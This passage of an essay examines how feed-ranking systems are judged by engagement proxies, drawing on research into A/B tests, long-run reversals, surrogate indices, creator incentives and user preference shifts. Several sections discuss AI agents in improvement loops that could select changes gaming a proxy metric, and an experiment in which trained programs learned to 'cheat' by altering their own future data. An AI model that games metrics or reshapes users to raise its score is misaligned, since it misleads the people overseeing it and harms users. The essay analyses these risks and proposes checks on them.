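The Facebook and Instagram experiments during the 2020 US election, which Clegg cited in Meta's defence, only turned the algorithm off. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that consenting users who were moved to chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more content from moderate friends. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change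 significantly over three months.

These results are evidence against the idea that a ranked feed quickly makes people more extreme, or that a chronological one would quickly make them less so. They are weaker evidence that ranking has no political effect, because on X, turning the algorithm on had one even though turning it off did not. Untrustworthy content also rose when Facebook's ranking was removed, which counts against treating the chronological feed as the healthy option. This rise may be because Facebook's ranking at the time penalised posts that its software judged harmful.

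### Why people scroll past the point of enjoyment

People can spend more time on a feed without wanting more of it, just as they can finish a bowl of crisps they had meant to leave alone. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty misjudges what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) base a model of a feed on this comparison in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*.

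The user in the model has two selves. The considered self values each post at *v* on average, until it has had enough, and could spend the same time elsewhere for a value of *W*. After each post, it still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self simply reacts. With probability *p*, a post tempts it to go on to the next one, whatever the considered self would prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average, a visit then gives

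session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the posts that the user is glad to read. The second covers the posts that follow, which bring no value and cost *W* each. With invented values of *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.6, four versions of a feed compare as follows:

| Version of the feed | Posts the user wants | Extra posts | Session length | Net value |
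|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Holds real interest longer (*q* ≈ 0.93, *p* = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 8.4 |
| More tempting (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 2.0 |
| More tempting still (*q* = 0.9, *p* ≈ 0.86) | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0.0 |

An A/B test on session length would score the second and third versions as equal improvements of 40 per cent, although one raises the user's net value and the other cuts it by two thirds. The fourth version would score highest but leaves the user with no net value. If the feed becomes any more tempting, the user's considered self judges that visits are no longer worthwhile, and the user quits. Engagement in this model therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

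Tempting posts may also be better posts, as well-told stories often are. Suppose *v* rises gradually from 1.6 to 2.0 as *p* rises from 0 to 1. Net value then rises to a peak of 7.0 at *p* = 0.5, where sessions last 11 posts. As *p* rises further, sessions grow to almost 20 posts and net value falls to zero. This over-optimisation arises here without noise in the metric or bad intent. The platform in the model aims only to make users better off, but it can observe session length and not net value.

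Kleinberg and colleagues show that this can happen, but they don't estimate how often it does or measure *p* for any real feed. They also assume that users correctly predict how worthwhile an average visit will be, and that only the considered self's wishes count. A person who enjoys an aimless hour of videos might reject the second assumption.

### What a click leaves out

Engagement can miss what people value even when they never act against their own wishes. A click records that someone chose a post, but not how much the post was worth to them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies a platform that shows users two items at a time. Users always pick the option they value most, which may be to do something else instead. Popular items have moderate value for everyone, while niche items have high value for a few people and negative value for the rest.

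Suppose one user in ten is a niche fan. Popular items have an average value of 1, niche items have a value of 9 for fans and −1 for others, and all these values vary randomly from visit to visit. The paper's formulas then give the following results for a single visit:

| What the platform shows | Chance that a fan picks an item | Value to a fan | Chance that another user picks an item | Value to another user |
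|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular items | 84% | 1.9 | 84% | 1.9 |
| One popular, one niche | almost 100% | 9.0 | 76% | 1.4 |

The mixed offer lowers average engagement from 84 to 78 per cent, so a platform that judged it by a single visit would reject it. But the fans are almost five times better off, and engagement hardly reflects this because they were already picking something most of the time.

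Besbes and colleagues propose showing every user a mix of popular and niche items at first and watching what they choose. Users who ignore the niche items soon get two popular ones, so the loss of engagement is temporary. For a platform that values the next visit 99 per cent as much as the current one, the policy lowers total engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises users' total value by 53.4 per cent. For a platform that values only the current visit, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent and users' value rises by 29.3 per cent.

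Those percentages describe a limiting case in which fans are extremely rare and each gains an enormous amount, so the whole average improvement goes to very few people. Simulations with a less extreme spread of tastes also produced large gains in value for tiny losses in engagement. These results are theoretical, and a real platform would have to find out how many of its users have an undiscovered passion. But they suggest that a loop that rejects every change that slightly reduces engagement could be rejecting some of the most valuable ones.

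### Can people say what they want?

The main objection to studies like that of Milli and colleagues is that a stated preference is also a proxy. Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so they may claim to want serious reporting because it sounds better than gossip. They may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, or be tired by the fifteenth tweet. For these reasons, economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their stated preferences.

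Misreporting probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Participants who only wanted to look good would have rejected hostile tweets about either party, but Milli and colleagues found that participants kept the ones about their opponents. Likes and reposts on X also matched users' stated values reasonably well, but replies did not. So part of the gap comes from differences between kinds of engagement, and a company could reduce it by changing the weights in its ranking formula, without running a survey.

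People's answers about what they value depend on the question. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt the second kind was a better use of their time and were more willing to pay for the service that provided it and use it again. A company would therefore pick the first system if it asked users "Did you enjoy this?" and the second if it asked "Was this time well spent?"

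People's broad values are an even looser guide to what a feed should contain. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's feeds by the values they chose. The new order barely correlated with the engagement-based one, averaging 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. But while people recognised the value-based feed 72.6 per cent of the time when it used a single value, they did so only 61.5 per cent of the time when it used several. This makes it hard to claim that the value-based feed was plainly the one they wanted.

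Survey answers are more useful as a check on engagement than as a replacement for it, because the two measures tend to be wrong for different reasons. Someone might reply to a post out of anger, or praise a documentary in a survey out of vanity. If a ranking change raises replies but fewer people say they want to see the posts, the change deserves a closer look. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that many companies already rank posts partly by predicted survey answers and that doing so can improve user retention.

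### Harm to the user and harm to society

Even a perfect measure of what each user wants would leave out the feed's effects on other people. A user may enjoy a false rumour that harms a neighbour. A feed can also fail its user without hurting anyone else, for example by keeping them watching harmless cooking videos for an extra hour.

The findings above concern both users and society. The low ratings for political tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit are evidence of a downside for users. The shift in opinion on X is a possible effect on society, and whether it counts as harm depends partly on one's politics. People of any party can more easily object to a private company's ranking formula shifting public opinion without anyone intending it. The two concerns may conflict in the Meta experiment, where the chronological feed took up less of people's time but showed them more untrustworthy content.

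Ranking by stated preference could involve a similar tradeoff. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on users' values might become "value echo chambers", which he called scary. The third feed that Milli and colleagues built supports this concern, because users liked it better but saw less from the other side. The researchers also tested a variant that put the less hostile tweet first whenever a user had rated two equally. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side or overriding any preference they had expressed.

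## Do gains in short experiments last?

An A/B test can end before people have finished reacting to a change. Meta's agent moves on after three days, but someone tiring of an app may take months to open it less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It puts the typical experiment at three days to three months long, while companies care about results over a quarter or a year.

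The experiments below all tested changes that human engineers made, and some of the best-documented ones come from search engines and advertising, not feeds.

### Worse search results, more revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known case, a test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People searched again when they had not found what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked relevant next to bad results. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the bug counted as a success by their own measures.

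Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting up the number of queries:

queries per month = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users, so that number can't show whether a change helped. Queries per session are ambiguous, because they may rise when people are struggling and fall when people give up. Only sessions per user should clearly go up when the product improves, so Bing made it a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments.

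Suppose a user makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20. A bug that worsens the results and raises queries per visit to 2.3 lifts the total to 23, a gain of 15 per cent. If the poor results later cut the visits to 8, the total falls to 18.4, which is 8 per cent below the original 20.

Kohavi and colleagues expected such a loss but do not report tracking the affected users long enough to see it. A 2013 study that Sigerson and colleagues cite provides better evidence. Bing deliberately made its search results worse, and users first put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

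### How Google measured learning

A long experiment that adds advertisements to a page measures two effects together. Users immediately click more ads because they see more of them, but they may slowly learn to ignore ads. The immediate effect is usually much larger and varies with the seasons and with other changes to the system, so it can hide the effect of learning.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways in which Google's search advertising group separated the immediate effect of a change from the effect of what users learn over time. In the simpler design, one group sees more ads than the other for several months, and then both see the same ads. Any difference that remains must come from what the first group learned. The drawback is that experimenters have to wait until the end for the result.

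The other design measures users' learning day by day. Alongside the group that sees more ads every day, Google picks a new random set of users each day and shows them the same extra ads for that day only. Both groups see identical pages, but only the first has months of experience with the extra ads. The difference in their behavior on any day therefore shows how much the first group has learned so far.

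Google ran studies of about three months each on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Users' readiness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, following a roughly exponential curve. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute this to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before. People learned to ignore ads after poor ones and to pay more attention to them after good ones. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and says this was good for both users and the business.

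Such effects vary in size between services. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the music service Pandora assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The effects after a year could be more than double those at two months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. By contrast, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) report in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* that over three months the long-term effect of showing more ads was much smaller than the short-term one.

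### Reversals in feeds and notifications

The workshop paper that Milli and colleagues cited, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), describes two cases from feeds in which the sign of the effect changed. Sigerson and colleagues add a third, from Facebook's notifications.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
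| Facebook removed some quality signals from ranking for a random group | After a month, posts viewed up about 0.4% | After two years, lower overall activity |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time above the comparison group |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent above the control group |

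In Facebook's ranking test, the signals against clickbait and pages built to carry ads mattered most. A team that judged the test after a month would have concluded that fighting clickbait reduces engagement. YouTube's test provides similar evidence, although the description of it comes from an executive's account in a book.

The notifications experiment ran for more than a year. A likely explanation for its result is that sending fewer alerts reduces visits at first, but people who get only useful alerts keep reading them. Sigerson and colleagues give no figures for the size of the effect, and Meta, which described the experiment in a 2022 post, had an obvious interest in reporting good news.

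Long-run effects can build so slowly that they are almost undetectable in a fast loop. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that when a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, the share of the final effect present after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/30), or 7 per cent after three days and 28 per cent after two weeks.

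Suppose a change promotes clickbait. It immediately raises time per visit by 0.5 per cent and eventually lowers the number of visits by 1 per cent. The effect on total time on day *t* is then roughly

0.5 − 1.0 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/30)) per cent

| Day | Effect on total time |
|---|---|
| 3 | +0.43% |
| 14 | +0.22% |
| 30 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.38% |

A three-day test would find a gain of more than 0.4 per cent, and the change would eventually cost 0.5 per cent.

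Slow effects can also make a good change look worse in a short experiment than it is. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. Many engagement gains do last. Several platforms told the 2024 workshop that users kept on roughly chronological feeds were still spending much less time on the app months or years later.

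### How often the sign changes

Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought that reversals were rare, and that published work exaggerates how often they happen because reversals make better stories. Microsoft's experimenters once looked for a test in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and could not find one.

Netflix has published the most systematic comparison. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of data to predict the effects on day 63 for 1,098 versions of the service. Conclusions based on the predictions matched those based on the day-63 data about 95 per cent of the time. High agreement is easy to reach because most changes aren't worth launching. If only 50 of 1,000 changes deserve a launch, a rule that rejects everything is right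 95 per cent of the time. Among the changes that deserved a launch on the day-63 data, the early predictions identified 79 per cent in one result and 65 per cent in another, and missed the remaining improvements.

The workshop's consensus is informed opinion, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies keep few tests running for long, and usually stop the ones that start very badly or very well. Recent evidence on feeds is especially limited. Every reversal in the table dates from 2022 or earlier, and the seven-week X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is short by comparison.

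The participants also named exceptions: changes to content quality or relevance signals, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The first matters most for a feed, because an agent that uses bait to raise engagement lowers quality. However, even a two-year test usually measures use rather than satisfaction.

### Predicting the long run

Companies can't wait two years to judge each change, so some use a surrogate index. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the basic idea, which is to predict the missing long-run outcome from several short-run measures. A team fits the prediction model on old data that includes both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome, then applies it to the two groups in a new test. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

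The method rests on a strong assumption. In the usual version, as *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) states it, the long-run outcome must be independent of the treatment once the short-run measures are known:

P(long-run outcome | short-run measures, version) = P(long-run outcome | short-run measures)

If two users behaved identically in the first week, the version they saw must make no difference to how they behave later. The relationship between first-week behavior and later behavior must also be the same in the old data and the new test.

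Suppose old data show that people who open an app on three days in the first week are active on 40 per cent of days six months later, and people who open it on five days are active on 60 per cent. Of 1,000 users on the old version, 700 open it on three days and 300 on five, so the average six months later is 46 per cent. A new version moves 100 users from three days to five. The index predicts a rise to 48 per cent, regardless of why those users opened the app more often.

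| What the new version did | Predicted activity | Actual activity |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the posts, so the 100 users formed a habit | 48% | 48% |
| Sent reminders, which the 100 users later ignored | 48% | 46% |
| Sent reminders, which also drove away 50 three-day users for good | 48% | 44% |

In the second row, the new version has 400 five-day users, but only 300 of them have the habits that used to go with five days. Average activity among the 400 six months later is 55 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for five-day users on the old version. The same first week is now followed by less activity later, so the assumption has failed, but nobody can see this until the six months are over.

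One participant in the 2026 workshop described nearly the same case as "metric gaming". A team finds that engagement after 7 days correlates with engagement after 60 days, then raises 7-day engagement by sending a notification every 7 days. The team could add to the index the share of visits that begin with a notification, but this helps only if someone thinks of it beforehand and the old data include enough such visits.

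The confidence interval doesn't show whether the assumption is wrong either. According to Sigerson and colleagues, estimates from an index often have much narrower intervals than direct measurements of the long-run outcome, because the intervals account only for chance.

#### Learning from experiments instead of users

A second weakness is that short-term and long-term use can be correlated in the old data without one causing the other. People with more free time, for example, use an app more this week and also more in six months, even if nothing that happens this week affects the future. In the Pandora study, methods that relied on such differences between listeners often gave biased estimates of the long-run effect of ads, sometimes with the wrong sign.

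Past A/B tests avoid this problem because they assigned users to versions at random. Across many tests, a team can compare the effect on a short-run metric with the effect on the long-run outcome. But if one group happens to contain more keen users, it will score higher on both measures, and a change that had no effect will seem to support the metric.

The resulting error can be large. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, simulated 1,500 tests in which the true effects on the two metrics had a correlation of 0.2. The noise had twice the variance of the true effects and a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of

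(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

so a poor proxy looks like a decent one. One remedy is to split the users of each test at random into two halves, and compare the short-run effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves but the noise is independent. Another, which *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) develops for tests with very small effects, is to estimate how the true effects vary together after allowing for the noise.

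### Sensitivity against agreement

A good proxy metric has to predict the long-run outcome and move enough for a short test to detect. These requirements often conflict. Almost any change in a feed affects clicks. The number of days people open the app hardly moves in a week, but it is a better predictor of whether they will stay.

Tripuraneni and colleagues, who work at Google, combine both requirements in one number:

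proxy quality = agreement / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects)

Agreement is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the long-run outcome. The square root penalises a metric whose true effects are small compared with the noise. A test with more users has less noise, so the best metric depends on the size of the test. In the invented example below, the noise in the small test has 8 times the variance of the true effects for days active and the same variance as the true effects for clicks.

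| Metric | Agreement | Quality in a small test | Quality with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Clicks are a better guide than days active in the small test, but a worse one in the large test. An improvement loop that divides its users among many small tests would therefore have a good statistical reason to rely on clicks, which are more sensitive but agree less with what the company wants in the long run.

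Tripuraneni and colleagues tried the method on 307 past tests from a recommendation system. They combined three metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction and adjusted the weights to the size of each test. On tests held back from the fitting, the combination scored 0.302 for quality, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric.

Even the best of these is a weak guide to any one test. If the effects are normal and centred on zero, the chance that the measured proxy and the true long-run effect have the same sign is

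1/2 + arcsin(quality) / π

or about 60 per cent at a quality of 0.302, where a coin toss would give 50. That counts every test, including the many with effects so close to zero that the sign hardly matters.

Sometimes a company can measure its north-star metric during the test, but only with a lot of noise. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, a paper from Netflix, judges changes by a weighted average of the two:

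blended effect = *a* × effect on proxy + (1 − *a*) × effect on north star

The best weight *a* for the proxy falls as the test gets larger and rises with the proxy's quality. With the settings of Chou's simulation, his formula gives a weight of 0.93 with 1,000 users per group and 0.11 with 20,000. The proxy still matters at a weight of 0.11, because its effects are typically ten times as large in his units. He also shows that a company with an excellent proxy should run more tests and make them smaller. That is sound advice while the proxy stays excellent, but it makes more decisions depend on the proxy.

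All these methods need future changes to resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in every test, old or new, are independent draws from the same distribution. They call this a strong assumption but found no significant evidence against it in their data. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), when Netflix adopted a new proxy, it checked the metric on 123 past tests chosen because they were similar to the tests the metric would be used for. The company has since computed the metric for 257 tests.

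### When a loop chooses the changes

None of these papers tests a proxy on changes that an AI agent proposed, so we can only infer whether their methods would work in an improvement loop. A proxy that is reliable on past changes made by people may fail on changes that an agent selected because they raise the proxy.

In the reminder example, the index's prediction for the worst version was 4 percentage points too high. If one in 50 past changes was of this kind and the index was right about the rest, its average error was only 0.08 points, and it would probably pass a check against past tests. But if an agent keeps whatever raises first-week visits the most, such changes could make up half of its launches. The average error would then be 2 points, as large as the whole predicted gain in the example. Larger tests would not reduce this error, unlike the inflation that comes from picking lucky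 results.

Experience with changes made by people partly supports this. The workshop participants generally agreed that an index works well only for the class of experiments it came from, so an index built from notification experiments could be very misleading for ranking experiments. Google's model of how users learn to ignore ads predicted the results of a fairly wide range of changes to the ad system, but Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the page design much harder to model.

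However, human engineers also pick changes that raise their metrics, so past tests already include some of this selection. Much of what the YouTube agents launched was also ordinary engineering work, such as new training algorithms and architectures. A proxy might be reliable for those changes but unreliable for a rewritten reward, which alters what the ranking model is trained to predict.

Faster experimentation makes failures harder to catch. If the long-run effect of a change takes 90 days to measure, agents working in three-day cycles will make 30 decisions before the result of the first is available. At YouTube's rate of about a hundred experiments a week, they would run almost 1,300 in that time.

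A company could test the inference directly by picking some of the agent's successful changes at random, keeping a control group for each for six months, and comparing the results with the proxy's predictions. Sigerson and colleagues say that even a few long experiments are very valuable for checking an index. The random choice matters because engineers might otherwise leave out changes that already looked suspicious. The company would also need a matching set of human-made changes, because a proxy that failed equally on both sets would be a bad proxy regardless of who made the changes.

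## Can a metric rise because users and creators change?

A six-month control group shows how a new ranking affects the users who get it. But creators, who post for both groups, also respond to the ranking, and what users want may gradually change. Either change can raise engagement without giving the original users a better feed. The evidence comes from economic models, simulations and feeds that human engineers ran, and none of it comes from a feed that an AI agent was improving.

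### Creators who compete to be shown

In a model by Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality *q* and how many gaming tricks *g*, such as a sensational headline, to put into it:

engagement = *q* + *g*

value to the user = *q* − *g*/*t* + α

cost to the creator = *q* + γ*g*

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a post that took no effort. γ is below 1, so tricks take less effort than quality. Creators earn 1 if the platform shows their post. The user would accept any post with a value of at least zero, and the platform shows the one with the highest engagement among these.

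Suppose there are two creators, all users are identical, *t* and α are both 1, and tricks take no effort (γ = 0). If the platform picks posts at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so both creators post the effortless version, which is worth 1 to users.

Under engagement ranking, a creator whose post still has some value to users can add more tricks at no cost and overtake the other. Both do this until their posts are worth nothing to users. After that, a creator can add tricks only by also adding quality, or users would reject the post. The creators therefore compete on quality too, but each gain in quality pays for more tricks. In equilibrium, where neither creator can do better by changing strategy, they choose their quality at random between 0 and 1, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice. The paper's formulas give these averages for the post that users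 see:

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By quality, if it could observe it | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when users are identical and α is positive, meaning that an effortless post is worth seeing, engagement ranking produces better-made posts than random choice but leaves users worse off. This holds even if tricks take effort. If α is zero or negative, users gain nothing under either method. An effortless post may be worth seeing when it is a friend's holiday photo, but may not be when it is a stranger's hasty video.

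The model also implies that quality and tricks tend to rise together. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in the tweets from Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, using likes as a measure of quality and the tweet author's anger as a measure of tricks. The rank correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement.

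The paper suggests that platforms publish their ranking formulas. This would make tricks easier, because creators would no longer have to work out what the formula rewards. In the model, making tricks easier raises average quality, but it can also leave users worse off. In the example, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0 raises average quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but reduces the value to users from 0.08 to zero.

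#### When users differ

The comparison with random choice can reverse if there are two types of user. Immorlica and colleagues show this with a version of the model based on Kleinberg and colleagues' account of tempting feeds. Suppose half the users find an effortless post barely more valuable than whatever else they could be doing, and the other half find it 15 per cent more valuable. Tricks again take no effort. Creators who want to reach the first half have to limit their tricks. The second half often see the same posts, so they benefit from the competition on quality with fewer tricks than they would tolerate. The paper's formulas imply that engagement ranking then gives users at least 11 per cent more value in total than random choice.

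If the second half of users instead find a post 50 per cent more valuable than the alternative, creators more often target them separately, using as many tricks as those users will accept. Engagement ranking then gives users at most three eighths of the value they would get from random choice.

When users fall into many well-separated types, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. A creator who can win over only a small group has little reason to invest in quality, and less tolerant groups won't accept many tricks. A platform that cared only about engagement could therefore get more of it by ranking on quality, if it could measure quality.

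The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that creators care only about being shown and that the platform knows exactly which posts each user would reject. It explains how competition can use up the value of a feed, but it doesn't measure how much real creators use up.

### What creators did when the rewards changed

European parties told Facebook that its 2018 metric had pushed them towards attacks, but this evidence is self-reported. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) measured a response directly by comparing newspapers' Facebook posts with the print headlines of the same articles. In July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. Shen scored political slant by how often Democrats or Republicans in Congress use each phrase. Before the announcement, the gap in slant between headline and post was 0.71 points wider for each extra point of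 slant in the print headline. In the three weeks afterwards, this figure fell to 0.41. The gap in emotional tone did not change.

Average views per post fell by about a quarter over the same weeks, while engagement per view held steady. This suggests that the newspapers were responding to the ranking rather than to a change in readers' tastes. But posts that stay closer to print are not necessarily more moderate, since Shen's other regressions show that posts about slanted print stories kept more of that slant after the announcement. The clearest finding is that editors rewrote political headlines less once Facebook gave them less reach.

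Instagram's move towards video in 2022 produced a slower response. *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news* (Bauer and Soulié, 2025) covers more than 23,000 posts by about 20 French news outlets. Engagement with video posts rose by 45 per cent relative to picture posts, and the outlets increased the share of posts with video by an average of 5 per cent. The largest increase came only after late July, almost three months after Instagram's first announcement. The change applied to everyone, so there were no unaffected outlets for comparison.

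Two randomised experiments measured how much people post. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes a test with 4.9 million users in which Twitter showed some users' tweets more prominently for two weeks. Some of these users then posted much more, but most barely changed how much they posted. Each extra like, reply or repost a user received added about 8 seconds to the average user's time on Twitter over two weeks, and more than two minutes for the most responsive 1 per cent.

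In the other experiment, reported in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues hid a random selection of very popular creators from a tenth of a video platform's users for eight days. Those users watched 1.34 per cent less but uploaded 2.71 per cent more videos. An improvement loop that targets watch time would reject this change. Users in both groups could watch the extra videos, so comparing the groups could not capture any enjoyment that other people got from them.

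### Users who become easier to predict

A feed judged on how well it predicts clicks can score higher by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. The mix of users can change, for instance when inflammatory posts drive moderates away, or the same users can develop different interests. Some auto-induced shifts are welcome, such as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making drivers brake.

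Krueger and colleagues built a small test of when an algorithm exploits such a shift. A program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Its loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the first number's variance, say 1, from the next one.

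Under ordinary training, the program did not learn to cheat, because this training adjusts each prediction to reduce the current loss. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several copies of the program in parallel, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varied their settings. This loop compared the copies after several rounds, by which time cheating had improved the results of the copies that did it. It could produce high rates of cheating even though the loss function was the same.

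They found a similar effect in a simulated news feed. With the outer loop, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can speed up drift, but it doesn't show that real users drift. They also tried moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This stopped the cheating in the small tests but did not work well in the simulated feed.

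An improvement loop also selects versions of a feed by their results over several days, so it could in principle reward a version that changes its users. The comparison with these experiments is loose because their outer loop copied the trained models themselves, while an agent usually chooses only how to build and train them. Nobody has shown an agent exploiting such changes in users on a real feed.

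#### Predicting a shift before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to predict, before a new ranking goes live, how it would change users' preferences. The researchers train a model of how preferences change with what people see, and use it to simulate users under the new ranking. They then judge the recommendations by the preferences users started with and by those they would have developed if they had seen random posts. Training penalises a ranking that moves users too far from these preferences.

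For example, suppose ranking A scores 10 by users' later preferences and 9 by their original ones, while ranking B scores 12 and 4. A company that looks only at later preferences will choose B. If it adds the two scores, A wins by 19 to 16. These figures are invented, and the simple sum only illustrates the idea. However, counting original preferences also penalises a feed that teaches someone to enjoy opera.

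In simulations, the penalised rankings stayed significantly closer to the benchmarks, and the method's estimates correlated strongly with the simulated users' true values. The paper does not apply the method to real users. A company cannot observe their preferences directly, so it could check only whether the model predicts what they do.

#### What researchers have measured in people

Gauthier and colleagues found a political shift among users of X, which is evidence that a ranked feed can change real people. But they did not test whether the shift made users easier to predict or helped X's ranking.

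A lasting rise in use does not prove that tastes have changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Positive effects on use lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

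Luo and colleagues think that many users already liked celebrity videos more than the ranking system had predicted. When these users responded to the reminders, the system updated its predictions and showed them more such videos. On this account, the platform got better at serving an existing taste, but the campaign still failed at its purpose of getting people to sleep.

### What an A/B test can detect

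An ordinary A/B test can detect changes in users, since only one group gets the new ranking. But if those changes make users click more, the test will count them as a gain. To measure such changes with ads, Google showed both groups the same ads afterwards. The results would be harder to interpret on a personalised feed, because the ranking model has also learned something about each user, as it seems to have done with the sleep reminders. Asking both groups to rate the same set of posts would test more directly whether their tastes now differ.

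Changes in creators are much harder to detect. According to *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), this is because a platform can't easily assign creators to separate groups, and because creators often take time to adapt. When a test divides only the users, both groups see posts from the same creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) concludes that such a test cannot properly measure effects on creators.

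Suppose a new ranking initially raises satisfaction by 0.5 points but rewards bait. If everyone had the new ranking, the extra bait that creators made would eventually lower satisfaction by 2 points. The old ranking shows less bait, so the same posts would cost its users only 1 point. If creators respond in proportion to the share *s* of users who have the new ranking, then

new ranking = 0.5 − 2*s*

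old ranking = −*s*

measured difference = 0.5 − *s*

With 1 per cent of users on the new ranking, the test shows a gain of 0.49 points. With half of users on it, the test shows no difference, because both groups are half a point worse off than before. A full launch would lower satisfaction by 1.5 points. A three-day test would show the initial gain whatever share of users had the new ranking, because creators would hardly have begun to respond.

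The two groups can also affect each other through the training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new algorithm that promotes recent posts. Reactions from users of the new algorithm also train the old one, which then behaves differently than it would on its own.

#### Randomising something other than users

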